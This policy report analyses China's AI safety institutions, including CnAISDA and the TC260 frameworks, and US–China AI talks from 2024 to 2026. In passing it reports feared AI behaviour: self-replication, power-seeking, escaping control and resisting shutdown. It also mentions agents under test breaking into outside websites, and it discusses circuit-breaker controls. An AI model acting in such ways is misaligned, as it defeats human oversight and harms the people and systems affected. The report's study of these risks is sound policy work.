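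The bureaucracy debated the matter through the late summer and autumn. Sheehan was told that different parts of it competed for control of the new body, but he does not say which. In the end, the government approved a network of existing organisations instead of creating an agency. The network made its public debut in February 2025 at a side event of the AI summit in Paris.

The association's members include Tsinghua's AI governance institute, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under MIIT. One of the two, the China Center for Information Industry Development, is a surprising choice because it has done little work on AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to handle administration, or to speak for industrial development among members who mostly work on safety.

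Setting up a network let the government avoid choosing among the rival institutes, which fits the view that Chinese agencies bargain over policy. But Canada, France and India had also built their institutes out of existing organisations, so the network structure alone is not evidence of bureaucratic deadlock.

It is not clear who gave the final approval. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who announced the association in Paris, wrote only that it had government support. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues thought the NDRC might have been the sponsor. A year later Sheehan wrote that he and others had been told CnAISDA was under the NDRC, although it is not formally part of the government. The two accounts are not independent, because Sheehan and Singer run the same research programme at the Carnegie Endowment. If the report is right, the NDRC, the economic planning agency, secured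 a body concerned with AI risk ahead of the CAC and MOST, which would fit its reported role as coordinator of AI policy.

An attentive outsider could have anticipated the association from a slide that Zeng showed at the United Nations in September 2024. It named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a literal translation of the Chinese name under which CnAISDA appeared five months later. At the time, though, the network might have been just one more bid, because officials were still arguing.

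### What CnAISDA can and cannot do

The association's main job is to speak for China in discussions with foreign safety institutes. Its members can also advise the government, as many of them already did. The association itself does not test models. In mid-2025 it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas Britain's safety institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. The association's listed address and telephone number were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English.

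Several members have tested models for dangers such as advice on making hazardous chemicals. They include the Shanghai laboratory, the Beijing academy and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), MIIT's other research body in the network. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of these evaluations is sometimes unclear. None of the three can use its results to stop a company from releasing a model.

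CnAISDA presents itself slightly differently in English and Chinese. Safety comes before development in its English name but after it in its Chinese name. In the English version of the document it shared in Paris, CnAISDA called for "early warning thresholds" for systems that might threaten human existence, while in the Chinese version it called only for early warnings. Setting a threshold would commit someone to deciding what level of danger is unacceptable. But both versions mention existential risk, so the drafters did not add the idea only for foreign readers.

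The network came too late for its original purpose, because the international institutes had already held their first meeting and the new Trump administration had little interest in the subject. CnAISDA may have mattered more inside China, where it gave Yao, Xue and their colleagues a recognised platform. Singer and colleagues, who are hopeful about its effects, still think the government backed it mainly to take part in global discussions.

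### A list of risks, in two versions

The CAC approached the subject through technical standards. On 9 September 2024, less than two months after the plenum, its standards committee TC260 published an AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework separates dangers within AI systems, such as faulty training data or decisions that nobody can explain, from those that arise when people use the systems.

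Most of the risks in version 1.0 are familiar, such as fraud, discrimination, leaked state secrets and false answers. The drafters also wrote, near the end of the list, that a future AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) calls this passage a "final flourish" and describes the document as a roadmap or wishlist. Concordia AI found that the framework's technical measures mostly did not address these extreme risks.

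The passage resembles what the scientists had been saying. In March 2024 Yao and other Chinese and foreign experts met in Beijing and agreed on five "red lines" that AI should never cross. Two of them, self-replication and power-seeking, are also in the framework. But TC260 had already listed deception and self-replication as long-term risks that February, in a document on chatbot testing. The drafters were probably following the same international research as the scientists, and may not have needed the Beijing statement to learn of these risks.

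TC260 and CNCERT, China's computer emergency response centre, released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. The new version kept the original structure and added detail and a system for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Contributors included government research bodies, universities, Alibaba and Huawei. The table shows how the framework treats three of its nearly 30 risks, based on Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025).

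| Risk | What could happen | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons misuse | Extremists use AI to learn about nuclear, biological or chemical weapons and missiles | Keep sensitive material out of training data |
| Loss of control | AI systems escape human direction | People keep the final decision; "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations |
| Open models | Defects spread to every product built on a model; criminals train malicious versions | Assess more carefully how security flaws spread |

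The drafters identified these dangers more easily than they found remedies for them. They worry that terrorists will learn about weapons through retrieval, a technique in which a model looks up documents while answering a question. Removing material about weapons from the training data would limit what a model remembers but not what it can look up. A one-click control works only if someone notices the problem in time and the system cannot get around the control. For open models, the drafters propose further study, which Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying. Chinese companies publish many of the world's leading open models, and the government supports the practice.

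The grading system uses three factors: how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. A capable model that helps run power stations across the country would presumably rank well above a simple one that sorts holiday photographs. The framework leaves each industry's regulator to adapt the scheme. Two of the three factors concern use, which could be a weakness, because a powerful model might be dangerous in the laboratory before it has any users.

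Neither version is legally binding. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first as a set of tools to prepare for more detailed rules. The American government's AI risk management framework of January 2023 is also not binding, but Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its framework into binding standards much faster.

### From the framework to standards

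In January 2025 TC260 published a draft list of the standards it would need to carry out version 1.0 of the risk framework, including some on loss of control and on AI-assisted cyber attacks. By October it had finished several on labelling AI-generated content. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks.

TC260 has since set up a working group on AI safety, WG9. In 2026 Sheehan reported that version 2.0 was the roadmap for batches of new standards, many of them led by WG9. He expects the group to become central to how the Party and state handle the most serious AI risks, but he does not name a finished standard on loss of control or weapons. Labelling was an easier place to start because an inspector can see whether a video has a label, whereas there is no agreed test, in China or elsewhere, for whether a model would resist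 being shut down.

The official texts show a pattern when they are set side by side.

| Date | Text | Issued by | What it says about control | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Ethical norms for AI | MOST's expert committee | AI always under human control | Advice |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Xi | Almost the same words | Diplomatic statement |
| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | Central Committee | Oversight for AI anquan; no danger named | Instruction to Party and state |
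| September 2024 | Framework 1.0 | TC260 | AI may compete with humans for control | Voluntary |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | TC260 and CNCERT | Human control systems and circuit breakers | Voluntary |

The texts that describe a loss of control in detail have no legal force, and the text with the most political weight does not mention it. This may be an ordinary division of labour in which leaders set a direction and experts add the details. It would also suit leaders who are willing to let experts study a danger but not to commit to acting on it.

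### Does safety mean control of information?

Singer, Elmgren and Guest argue for optimism. They see the association as a victory for a small group of experts who are sincerely worried about catastrophe and who brought ideas from abroad into a very different political system without a treaty. They also cite Xi's speech at the April 2025 study session as a sign that the group might be influencing the leadership.

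Their evidence includes company behaviour. In May 2024 the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI joined an international pledge to set safety limits for advanced models. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a domestic version that December, drafted by an industry alliance under MIIT's guidance. The signatories promised to advance research on frontier safety, meaning the risks of the most capable models. But the pledge set no deadline, and Concordia AI found it unclear how the companies would carry it out.

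China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, replied in 2025 that Western researchers were seeing agreement where there was little. Ten of the 17 companies had also helped to write the national standard for testing chatbots, which lists violations of "core socialist values" first among its risks. A set of sample questions linked to the standard treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. The companies knew about this standard when they signed the pledge, so on this view they understood "AI safety" to mean political safety first.

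The organisation also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving the culture of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in Xinjiang. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and praised government policy. Alibaba's model named some programmes but added official ones. The test was small, with three chatbots and a few questions, though the result agrees with other evidence of censorship. It shows that the companies enforce political limits, but doesn't show what they do about weapons or loss of control.

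A further objection is that definitions of catastrophe differ. China Media Project points out that some Western safety researchers count AI-assisted authoritarian rule as a catastrophic risk. For them, a government that uses AI to shape public opinion is causing one of the harms that safety work should prevent, so its concern about weapons does not mean it shares their goals.

In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, an article for the American legal publication Lawfare, Yaqiu Wang (2026) argues that regime security is central to what Beijing means by AI safety. She adds that nobody outside the state can press it to change course, because the authorities have closed or silenced the independent groups, lawyers and labour activists who might have done so.

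One of her examples is Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua who criticised facial recognition in the Beijing subway and later a proposed national internet identity system. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. Yao works at the same university and has told a major Shanghai conference that AI could eliminate humanity. The difference suggests that experts are free to warn about the dangers of AI, but take a serious risk if they criticise how the state uses technology.

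The hopeful side can fairly answer part of this by pointing out that a government can censor chatbots and also worry about biological weapons, and that the plenum's drafters put the two subjects in separate sections. The Party also has its own reason to fear a loss of control because, as Sheehan and Singer observe, an AI that escapes human control also escapes the Party's. Its leaders put so much effort into controlling people that they probably worry about losing control of machines too.

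The sceptics have the better evidence about China's priorities. Its binding tests mainly cover content and individual and commercial rights, while its work on extreme risk is still mostly voluntary. Wang's argument also exposes a weakness in the scientists' position. They can persuade leaders who are willing to listen, but they have no voters, courts or campaign groups to turn to if the leaders lose interest.

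The hopeful account is therefore convincing about the scientists and what they have managed to put into technical documents, but much less so about the leaders. A wish for international standing and a general concern about public emergencies could explain the leaders' known actions up to 2025. Xi's July 2026 reference to loss of control strengthened the hopeful case, but he was speaking to an international audience.

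### What officials have done

Chinese institutions published about 18 papers a month on frontier AI safety in 2024, up from about seven in 2023, according to Concordia AI. The number of research groups publishing steadily rose from 11 to 24 between May and December 2024. Most of the new groups were at universities, so these figures are better evidence of what scientists want to study than of what the leadership wants.

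The Five-Year Plan adopted in March 2026 contains substantive passages on AI safety, whereas the previous plan had only a brief reference, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*. Creating WG9 was a more practical step, because Chinese regulators use standards to test models.

The government has made less progress on institutions. The Asia Society described the gap between skill and authority in mid-2026, and the technical institutes also seemed to lack the links with the police and biosecurity experts that they would need to test models under classified conditions. Two years after the Party called for oversight systems, the government had a list of risks and a group writing standards, but it did not have an inspector.

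AI agents are a more immediate test of officials' concern about loss of control than any of these documents. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that attracted many users in early 2026, can operate a person's computer and use their files and accounts. Limits on it in government offices, or warnings about leaked passwords, would be ordinary cybersecurity, which both the hopeful and the sceptical accounts would predict. Requiring developers to prove that an agent stops when told to, or that it cannot give itself new permissions, would show concern about loss of control. Sheehan describes the CAC's recent work on agents as focused on practical risks.

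The most telling evidence would be a Chinese model held back because it had failed a test for weapons knowledge or loss of control. This might already have happened without outsiders hearing of it, since officials could give the order privately, as they did with Nvidia's chips, and the company could blame the delay on technical problems. But the registration system is not designed to produce such delays, because its published pass marks are for acceptable answers and correct refusals. That would change if WG9 wrote a pass mark for dangerous abilities and the CAC made it a condition of release.

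## US–China government talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

CnAISDA's scientists can discuss AI risks with foreign colleagues, but they have no authority to negotiate for China. A foreign ministry department led the Chinese side in official talks with the United States in 2024, and a vice premier who handles trade led it in 2026. The two governments have often published different accounts of the same meeting, and the differences help show what each was willing to put in writing.

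### Geneva, May 2024

At first the Biden administration wanted talks on AI more than Beijing did. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China at the White House's National Security Council, recalls that Beijing gave the idea "the cold shoulder". Chinese officials were unhappy about American export controls. Gewirtz says they changed their minds when they realised that other countries expected the two powers to show leadership and that China would give up little by talking.

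The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The table follows Sheehan, who is not certain that his American list is complete.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Foreign ministry | National Security Council and State Department |
| Other participants | MOST, NDRC, CAC, MIIT, Central Foreign Affairs Commission (a Party body) | Commerce Department |

China's delegation included most of the civilian agencies that make AI policy, but the foreign ministry led it through its department for North America and Oceania. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* infers that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady relations with Washington, much as it had used climate talks. The makeup of the delegation supports this reading. The delegation also included no police, intelligence or military body, so none of its members could have made commitments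 about cyber operations or weapons.

The two governments issued separate accounts and no joint statement. Both called the talks constructive and wanted to continue them. In its account, the United States raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, while China used its own account to object to American restrictions on its AI industry. China also wanted the United Nations to take the central role in setting AI rules, which the United States did not endorse. The meeting produced no project or agreement.

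### The nuclear statement

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima for the last time as presidents. The White House announced that they had affirmed the need for people to keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026 the Asia Society called this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

The May talks in Geneva may deserve less credit for the nuclear agreement than they sometimes get. The delegations agreed on nothing specific there, and Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, also discussed AI directly with China's foreign minister, Wang Yi. aisafetychina nevertheless writes in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* that the Geneva meeting "produced" the agreement.

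The understanding covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon. It leaves open whether AI may interpret radar signals or recommend targets to the person who decides. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on more detailed controls. Xi probably gave up little by agreeing, since he has worked hard to control his generals and is unlikely to want a machine to make this decision. That is a guess about his motives, but it is a reason not to read the statement as evidence of a wider fear of AI.

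### The agreement in Beijing

The dialogue stopped after Trump returned to office in January 2025. The Asia Society mainly blames the use of generalist diplomats and White House officials to run it, rather than institutions able to assess advanced models. Gewirtz says instead that Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials openly mocked AI safety, so Washington did not want the talks. Gewirtz worked for the previous administration and is hardly neutral, but his account fits the timing better. A stronger technical team would also have had little to do under a government that rejected AI safety.

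American officials became more interested in talks in spring 2026, after the AI company Anthropic briefed them on Mythos, a model with alarming cyberattack abilities. Trump then visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and the two leaders agreed to open a government dialogue on AI.

China's foreign ministry formally announced the dialogue on 19 May. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the leaders had agreed to it but did not say what it would cover. About a month later, the White House had still not issued a statement. Trump told Fox News that the two sides might agree on guardrails, though it was hard to do so "when we are competing with each other". His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they would discuss how to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals.

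Sheehan thought at the time, without inside information, that Washington was pushing the subject. If so, the Americans put AI on the agenda in both 2024 and 2026, and Beijing agreed to talk. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (September 2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua, complained that Beijing had yet to publish a clear agenda, which let the United States shape much of the discussion. This is unusually direct criticism from someone inside China's policy community.

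In May, an outsider could reasonably have predicted that a dialogue would take place, but not when. Bessent suggested that it might start in four to eight weeks, but it took about four months.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

Vice Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York on 20 September. The official Chinese report, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026), describes economic and trade talks and has one sentence on AI: "They also held dialogues on AI-related issues."

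Bessent said much more. According to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), he announced that the two sides had agreed on a formal channel, including an emergency hotline, and would seek common ground on major risks such as AI agents that escape control. The two sides would meet again in Shenzhen in November.

Four days later China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). So Beijing was handling AI in the same channel as tariffs and farm purchases. This gives AI a senior negotiator and regular meetings, but a trade dispute could interrupt discussions of AI accidents.

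Xi met Trump at the White House the same day. He urged that AI remain under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *‘Always under human control’* that, according to the Chinese readout, Xi also proposed that the two countries continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI.

The summit produced two agreements. The countries would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* compares the two governments' accounts, which largely match on these points. This makes the agreements the best-documented result of the 2026 talks.

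The two governments use different terms for the technology. The Chinese foreign ministry announced a "China-US AI Dialogue", but *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". According to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026), the White House also said the leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Chinese official reports in English have kept using "AI", so Xi may have accepted Trump's use of "super intelligence" without adopting it himself.

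The American name is also misleading because the Trump administration uses "superintelligence", or "SI", to mean AI in general. AI researchers normally use the word for a hypothetical system far more capable than people. The name is therefore no evidence that the two governments are negotiating over superhuman machines.

The incident channel could be useful even between rivals. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that the American company OpenAI was testing broke into outside websites. If such an agent entered a Chinese power company's network, Beijing might take it for an American attack, and a quick message could help prevent retaliation. But neither government has published a definition of an "incident" or said who would answer the call. A stolen model, an intrusion by an agent and a market crash caused by trading software would concern different Chinese agencies.

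### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent set out what Washington wanted from the next summit. He said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) pointed out that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

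Xi and Trump met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The Chinese readout, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control".

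In its readout, Xinhua reports that the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole, but it presents the sentence on AI as Xi's view of what they should do. The readout doesn't mention the incident channel, the dialogue or the testing of models.

Xi's phrase is close to the wording of his 2023 governance initiative. The setting was new in 2026, when he said it to an American president and had it published. This shows that the phrase has become a settled Chinese position, but Xi named no specific failures, so outside observers can't tell from it which ones he has in mind.

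The day after the meeting, Bessent described a bigger result, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing two different promises, one covering "any military decisions" and the other covering only the launch of a "major military operation". The second would still allow a commander to order an attack and then let drones choose their own targets.

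No written statement from the Shenzhen talks includes an agreement on human control of military AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump gave a less specific account, saying that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards on AI but had not discussed definitions, iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reports. The leaders may well have talked about keeping people in charge of weapons, since Xi's published remark is close to that. But the claim that they reached an agreement rests on one American official's description of the conversation, which Beijing has not confirmed. The 2024 nuclear statement covers much less, but the White House published it in the President's name.

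The next round of the dialogue was due a week later, on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a report in Taiwan's United Daily News. It said the two sides were preparing the round through the trade mechanism. This report is the only source for the date, and it is evidence only that the round was planned. Trump and Xi were also expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

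### Neither government offers to slow down

Some American politicians and researchers want governments to slow or pause the development of advanced AI. Beijing has given no sign that it would accept this. On 28 September it called the new dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). In a single sentence in May, Guo spoke of both promoting AI's development and governing it. The Chinese reports of the New York and Shenzhen talks do not mention slowing down, and a promise to do so would be hard to reconcile with the adoption targets of AI Plus.

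Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, said before the Beijing summit that the two sides should "check brakes before setting off". He was presenting safety as preparation for moving ahead, as Ding Xuexiang did at Davos when he spoke about brakes and acceleration.

Chinese scholars have also warned against using safety talks to restrain China. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants the two countries to share methods for testing models and reporting incidents. But she says China would not accept a passive role in a risk assessment system that the United States alone had defined, and that safety should not become an excuse to restrict open-source models or scientific exchange. She was not speaking for the government, though her conditions are consistent with its complaints about export controls.

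Trump's position leaves Beijing little reason to make the first offer. He says the United States is far ahead and that he does not want new guardrails to endanger its lead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks this confidence gives Trump more room to approve talks, but that an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Sheehan also expects little from any bargain in which each country holds back because the other does. He would rather see specialists compare how they test models.

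### Whom China sends to international summits

China's choice of envoys to multilateral meetings is further evidence of who speaks for it on AI. It sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister at MOST, to the British safety summit of November 2023. Sheehan says China sent Zhang Guoqing, the vice premier who oversees industry, to the Paris summit of February 2025, but the Asia Society says a MOST vice-minister represented China there.

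Both accounts could be right if Zhang led the delegation and the vice-minister attended or spoke at part of the event. Sheehan's account of who led is more convincing because he names the person and explains the choice. He says Chinese leaders believed that Britain had invited them at the last minute, whereas France sent an early leader-level invitation. The Paris summit also focused more on the uses of AI and less on its dangers, which suited a vice premier for industry.

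If Zhang did lead, his seniority is weak evidence that Beijing had become more worried about AI between the two summits. China may have sent someone more senior only because France had issued a better invitation and the meeting was more congenial. The more senior representatives also had less expertise in AI. Wu had worked on AI, while Zhang had worked in the arms industry and He Lifeng is an economist.

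### Those who can test and those who can decide

The Asia Society argues that an "expertise-authority gap", as well as mistrust, will limit what the US and China can achieve in talks. The people who know how to test an advanced model for dangerous abilities usually have no power over its release, and the officials who have that power cannot judge the tests.

The US government's best AI testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. American AI companies voluntarily let it examine their models, and it cannot block a release. It is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. An executive order in June set up a classified review of models' cyber abilities, but companies can decline to take part.

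In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a few other institutes test models, while the CAC decides which services may reach the public. American and Chinese testers would have difficulty working together, because CAISI is a government agency and its nearest Chinese equivalent, CnAISDA, is not. One of CnAISDA's members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is also on a US trade blacklist.

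Xiao uses the same phrase for a slightly different gap, between governments and the companies and universities where most of the knowledge is. As a modest remedy, she suggests that agencies on each side name emergency contacts first and build more formal crisis arrangements later.

If Washington and Beijing agreed to compare tests for whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, He Lifeng could approve the exchange, but he would need Chinese specialists to say which results were alarming and a regulator with power over companies to act on them. The specialists might ask to examine American models, since Chinese researchers argue that a proper safety assessment requires access to the system. American officials could easily see that request as an attempt to obtain their technology. Another difficulty, according to Sheehan, is that learning to test for an ability may help a country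 develop it.

The two sides may also rank the dangers differently. Sheehan says Chinese experts have long been more sceptical than Americans of the risk that terrorists will use AI to make biological weapons, and he tentatively suggests that China feels less threatened by foreign terrorist groups. Gewirtz disagrees, describing the Party as obsessed with worst cases. He thinks its experts doubted that AI would add much to what a terrorist could already do. If he is right, a convincing demonstration that it would could change Chinese minds, which would make technical exchanges more valuable.

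The gap better explains what talks can achieve than whether they happen. The leaders reached the nuclear understanding without testing a model, and they stopped and restarted the dialogue for political reasons. It is harder to imagine them agreeing on how to test models, or on what counts as a dangerous result, without officials who understand the tests.

### What Beijing's choice of lead would mean

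Before the 2026 talks began, Sheehan assessed the strengths and weaknesses of several agencies that might lead them for China. The table combines his assessment with the Asia Society's. Beijing has not explained its choices, so the signals in the middle column are inferences from what each agency does.

| Lead | What it would suggest | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| NDRC | Beijing wants a broad discussion of AI policy, including economic development, and may be ready to involve several ministries | Knows little about testing models for danger |
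| CAC | Beijing is ready to discuss compulsory testing and technical standards | Concentrates on content at home and has little experience of technical talks with foreign officials |
| Foreign ministry | Beijing sees AI mainly as a matter of diplomacy and international rules | Cannot direct the domestic agencies |

If the foreign ministry led the talks again, Sheehan would expect it to use its arms control department, whose head coordinates AI affairs. That would suggest that Beijing was treating AI as a strategic danger. Going back to the North America department would suggest that it was still mainly managing relations with Washington.

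He Lifeng's role does not fit neatly into any row. He used to run the NDRC, and his protégé Zheng Shanjie runs it now, so the NDRC may be doing much of the preparation. But the commerce ministry described the September talks as part of its own negotiations with Washington. Liao Min, a vice-minister of finance, also reportedly helped Bessent arrange the dialogue before the Beijing summit, although his ministry has little to do with AI.

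Beijing most likely chose He because Trump had chosen Bessent. The two men already negotiated with each other on trade, which is why Sheehan called He the most logical counterpart in the spring. His appointment is therefore weak evidence that Beijing sees AI as an economic matter. But it gives China a negotiator who can take a proposal to the Politburo, which the diplomats in Geneva could not do.

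He still cannot promise much on his own, because the CAC, the NDRC and the armed forces answer to other leaders. A promise to report AI incidents would depend on information from the CAC and the police, and a promise about weapons would need the military. The Asia Society thinks that Cai Qi could become important to the talks without attending them, because the CAC's warnings about AI can reach the top leadership quickly through him.

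The rest of the delegation would be more informative than its leader, but Xinhua's report on the New York talks names only He on the Chinese side. The Asia Society is watching for Zeng Yi, the scientist who warned the Security Council about human extinction. Zeng's presence, or that of officials from TC260's working group on AI safety, would suggest that Beijing wanted a technical discussion.

### Results and announcements

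The talks have produced less than the announcements suggest.

| Subject | What is on record | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | White House announcement, November 2024 | Agreed in principle; no published means of checking |
| Government dialogue on AI | Both sides reported talks in Geneva in 2024 and New York in 2026 | Under way |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both sides announced it in September 2026 | Agreed; no confirmation by mid-November that it was working |
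| Sharing methods for testing models | Bessent's speech, November 2026 | An American expectation |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's interview, November 2026 | Unconfirmed by any written statement |

The dialogue has at least survived some friction. Xiao had advised both governments not to impose new technology restrictions just before a meeting, but the United States tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen summit, and Xi met Trump anyway. In the 2024 talks, Chinese officials had complained about such controls. Beijing now seems to think the dialogue is worth keeping despite the controls, perhaps to preserve the trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027.

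The incident channel will be the easiest of these promises to check, because both governments could publish the names of the responsible agencies and a definition of an incident without revealing secrets. If Beijing names the CAC or its emergency response centre, CNCERT, a warning would reach people who can investigate it. If it names only the foreign ministry or He's trade team, those officials would have to pass the warning on to investigators, and there might not be much time to do that if, for example, an AI agent were loose in a power network.

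## What a conversation with a Chinese official can show

When a business leader or scholar meets a Chinese official privately, the visitor's account is usually the only public record. Government talks at least produce official statements that outsiders can compare.

### Elon Musk in Beijing

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, arrived in Beijing on 30 May 2023. He met the ministers for foreign affairs, commerce and industry. He also met Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, according to an unnamed source in The National's *Elon Musk says China looking to initiate AI regulations* (2023). On 5 June, after leaving China, Musk said he had discussed AI risks and the need for oversight with "senior leadership". He said his understanding from those conversations was that China would be "initiating AI regulation".

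Musk presented this as his own inference and didn't quote anyone, but The Korea Times (2023) began its report by saying that top officials had told him about plans for new regulations. Officials disclose much more by announcing a plan than by only agreeing that AI needs oversight.

The CAC had published its draft rules on generative AI on 11 April, seven weeks before Musk arrived, and Fortune (2023) reported on them the same day. China's rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media were already in force, so it was not "initiating" regulation. Anyone who had followed the news in April could have made Musk's prediction, so the final rules of July 2023 are not evidence that he learned anything in Beijing.

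Musk gave his fullest explanation on 12 July, the day before the CAC published those rules. He said he had warned China's leaders that a digital superintelligence could take power from the Communist Party. "I think that resonated", he said, according to Butts in *Elon Musk says China is ‘on team humanity’*, adding that he thought they were concerned about this risk and "taking action on regulation". But the rules dealt with matters such as chatbots' answers and training data, not with the risk of a superintelligence taking power. Musk was right that regulation was coming, but the evidence does not support his account of why, which was the part he could only have learned from a conversation.

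The officials may still have been worried, but an official could hardly disagree with a guest who says the Party should stay in power, and loses nothing by agreeing.

Musk's claims also became stronger. In June he spoke of "some very productive discussions". In November he told the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that AI safety had been "the main discussion in the leadership of China" and that "they took it seriously", according to IoT World Today's *Elon Musk Calls AI Force for Good at AI Safety Summit*.

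Musk had reasons to interpret what he heard favorably. That spring he had joined a call for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced AI, and a common objection was that China would never cooperate. Tesla also had a factory in Shanghai. The Washington Times (2023) reports that Musk told members of the US Congress he was "kind of pro-China" and had "some vested interests" there. Mike Gallagher, who led a House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, rejected Musk's claim that China was on "team humanity".

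One of Musk's forecasts did prove correct. He said in July that China was interested in a cooperative international framework for AI (Confino, 2023). In November, China attended the British safety summit and signed its declaration. Musk could not have learned of this interest from the April draft, so his hosts may have told him about it. But the declaration was not binding, so signing it showed only that China was willing to take part.

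### Seven years of talks between Brookings and Tsinghua

Unofficial talks between scholars, former officials and companies are known as Track II, while talks between governments are Track I. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security with Tsinghua University for seven years. Two American participants, David Edelman and Ryan Hass, who both used to work in the US government, discussed it in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026).

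Edelman says the dialogue depends on mutual interest rather than trust, and that participants explore ideas, not policies, while their governments keep "total deniability". He thinks Track II's advantage over official talks is time, not better access, because serving officials cannot spend a hundred hours on a dialogue or write long studies of every problem. Hass describes progress as "very jagged", with some meetings that seem to achieve nothing and others that suddenly achieve a lot.

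Deniability helps people speak freely, but it also means nobody can treat their remarks as a government position. If progress is as uneven as Hass says, a visitor who attends one meeting may misjudge the whole dialogue.

Edelman reports hearing two things from the Chinese side. One is real concern that terrorists could use AI to make biological weapons. This differs from Sheehan's impression that Chinese experts have been more sceptical of that danger than Americans. Chinese opinion may have changed, or the two men may have met different people. The national cybersecurity standards committee had listed weapons misuse as a risk by September 2025, but Edelman does not say when he first heard the concern, so it is unclear whether he heard it before or after the committee listed the risk.

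Edelman also heard people in Beijing say that AI is moving faster than their government can keep up with. He considers the remark significant, although he calls it a cliché in the United States. About ten weeks after his interview, China released an updated AI safety framework. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* reports that the framework described a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, and warned that AI's speed and direction might "exceed human anticipation and control". This warning resembles the earlier remark, though the remark was too general to predict what the framework would say.

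Hass correctly expected "some semblance of progress" on AI by the time Trump and Xi met in September, but he inferred this from the diplomatic calendar. The leaders had announced a dialogue in May knowing they would soon meet again, and he thought they would not otherwise have raised expectations. He had helped run Xi's previous state visit to the United States, and that experience seems to have been more useful for this forecast than anything he reports hearing from Chinese scholars.

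Both men have put years into the dialogue and want it to matter, but neither gives an example of Beijing changing a policy because of it.

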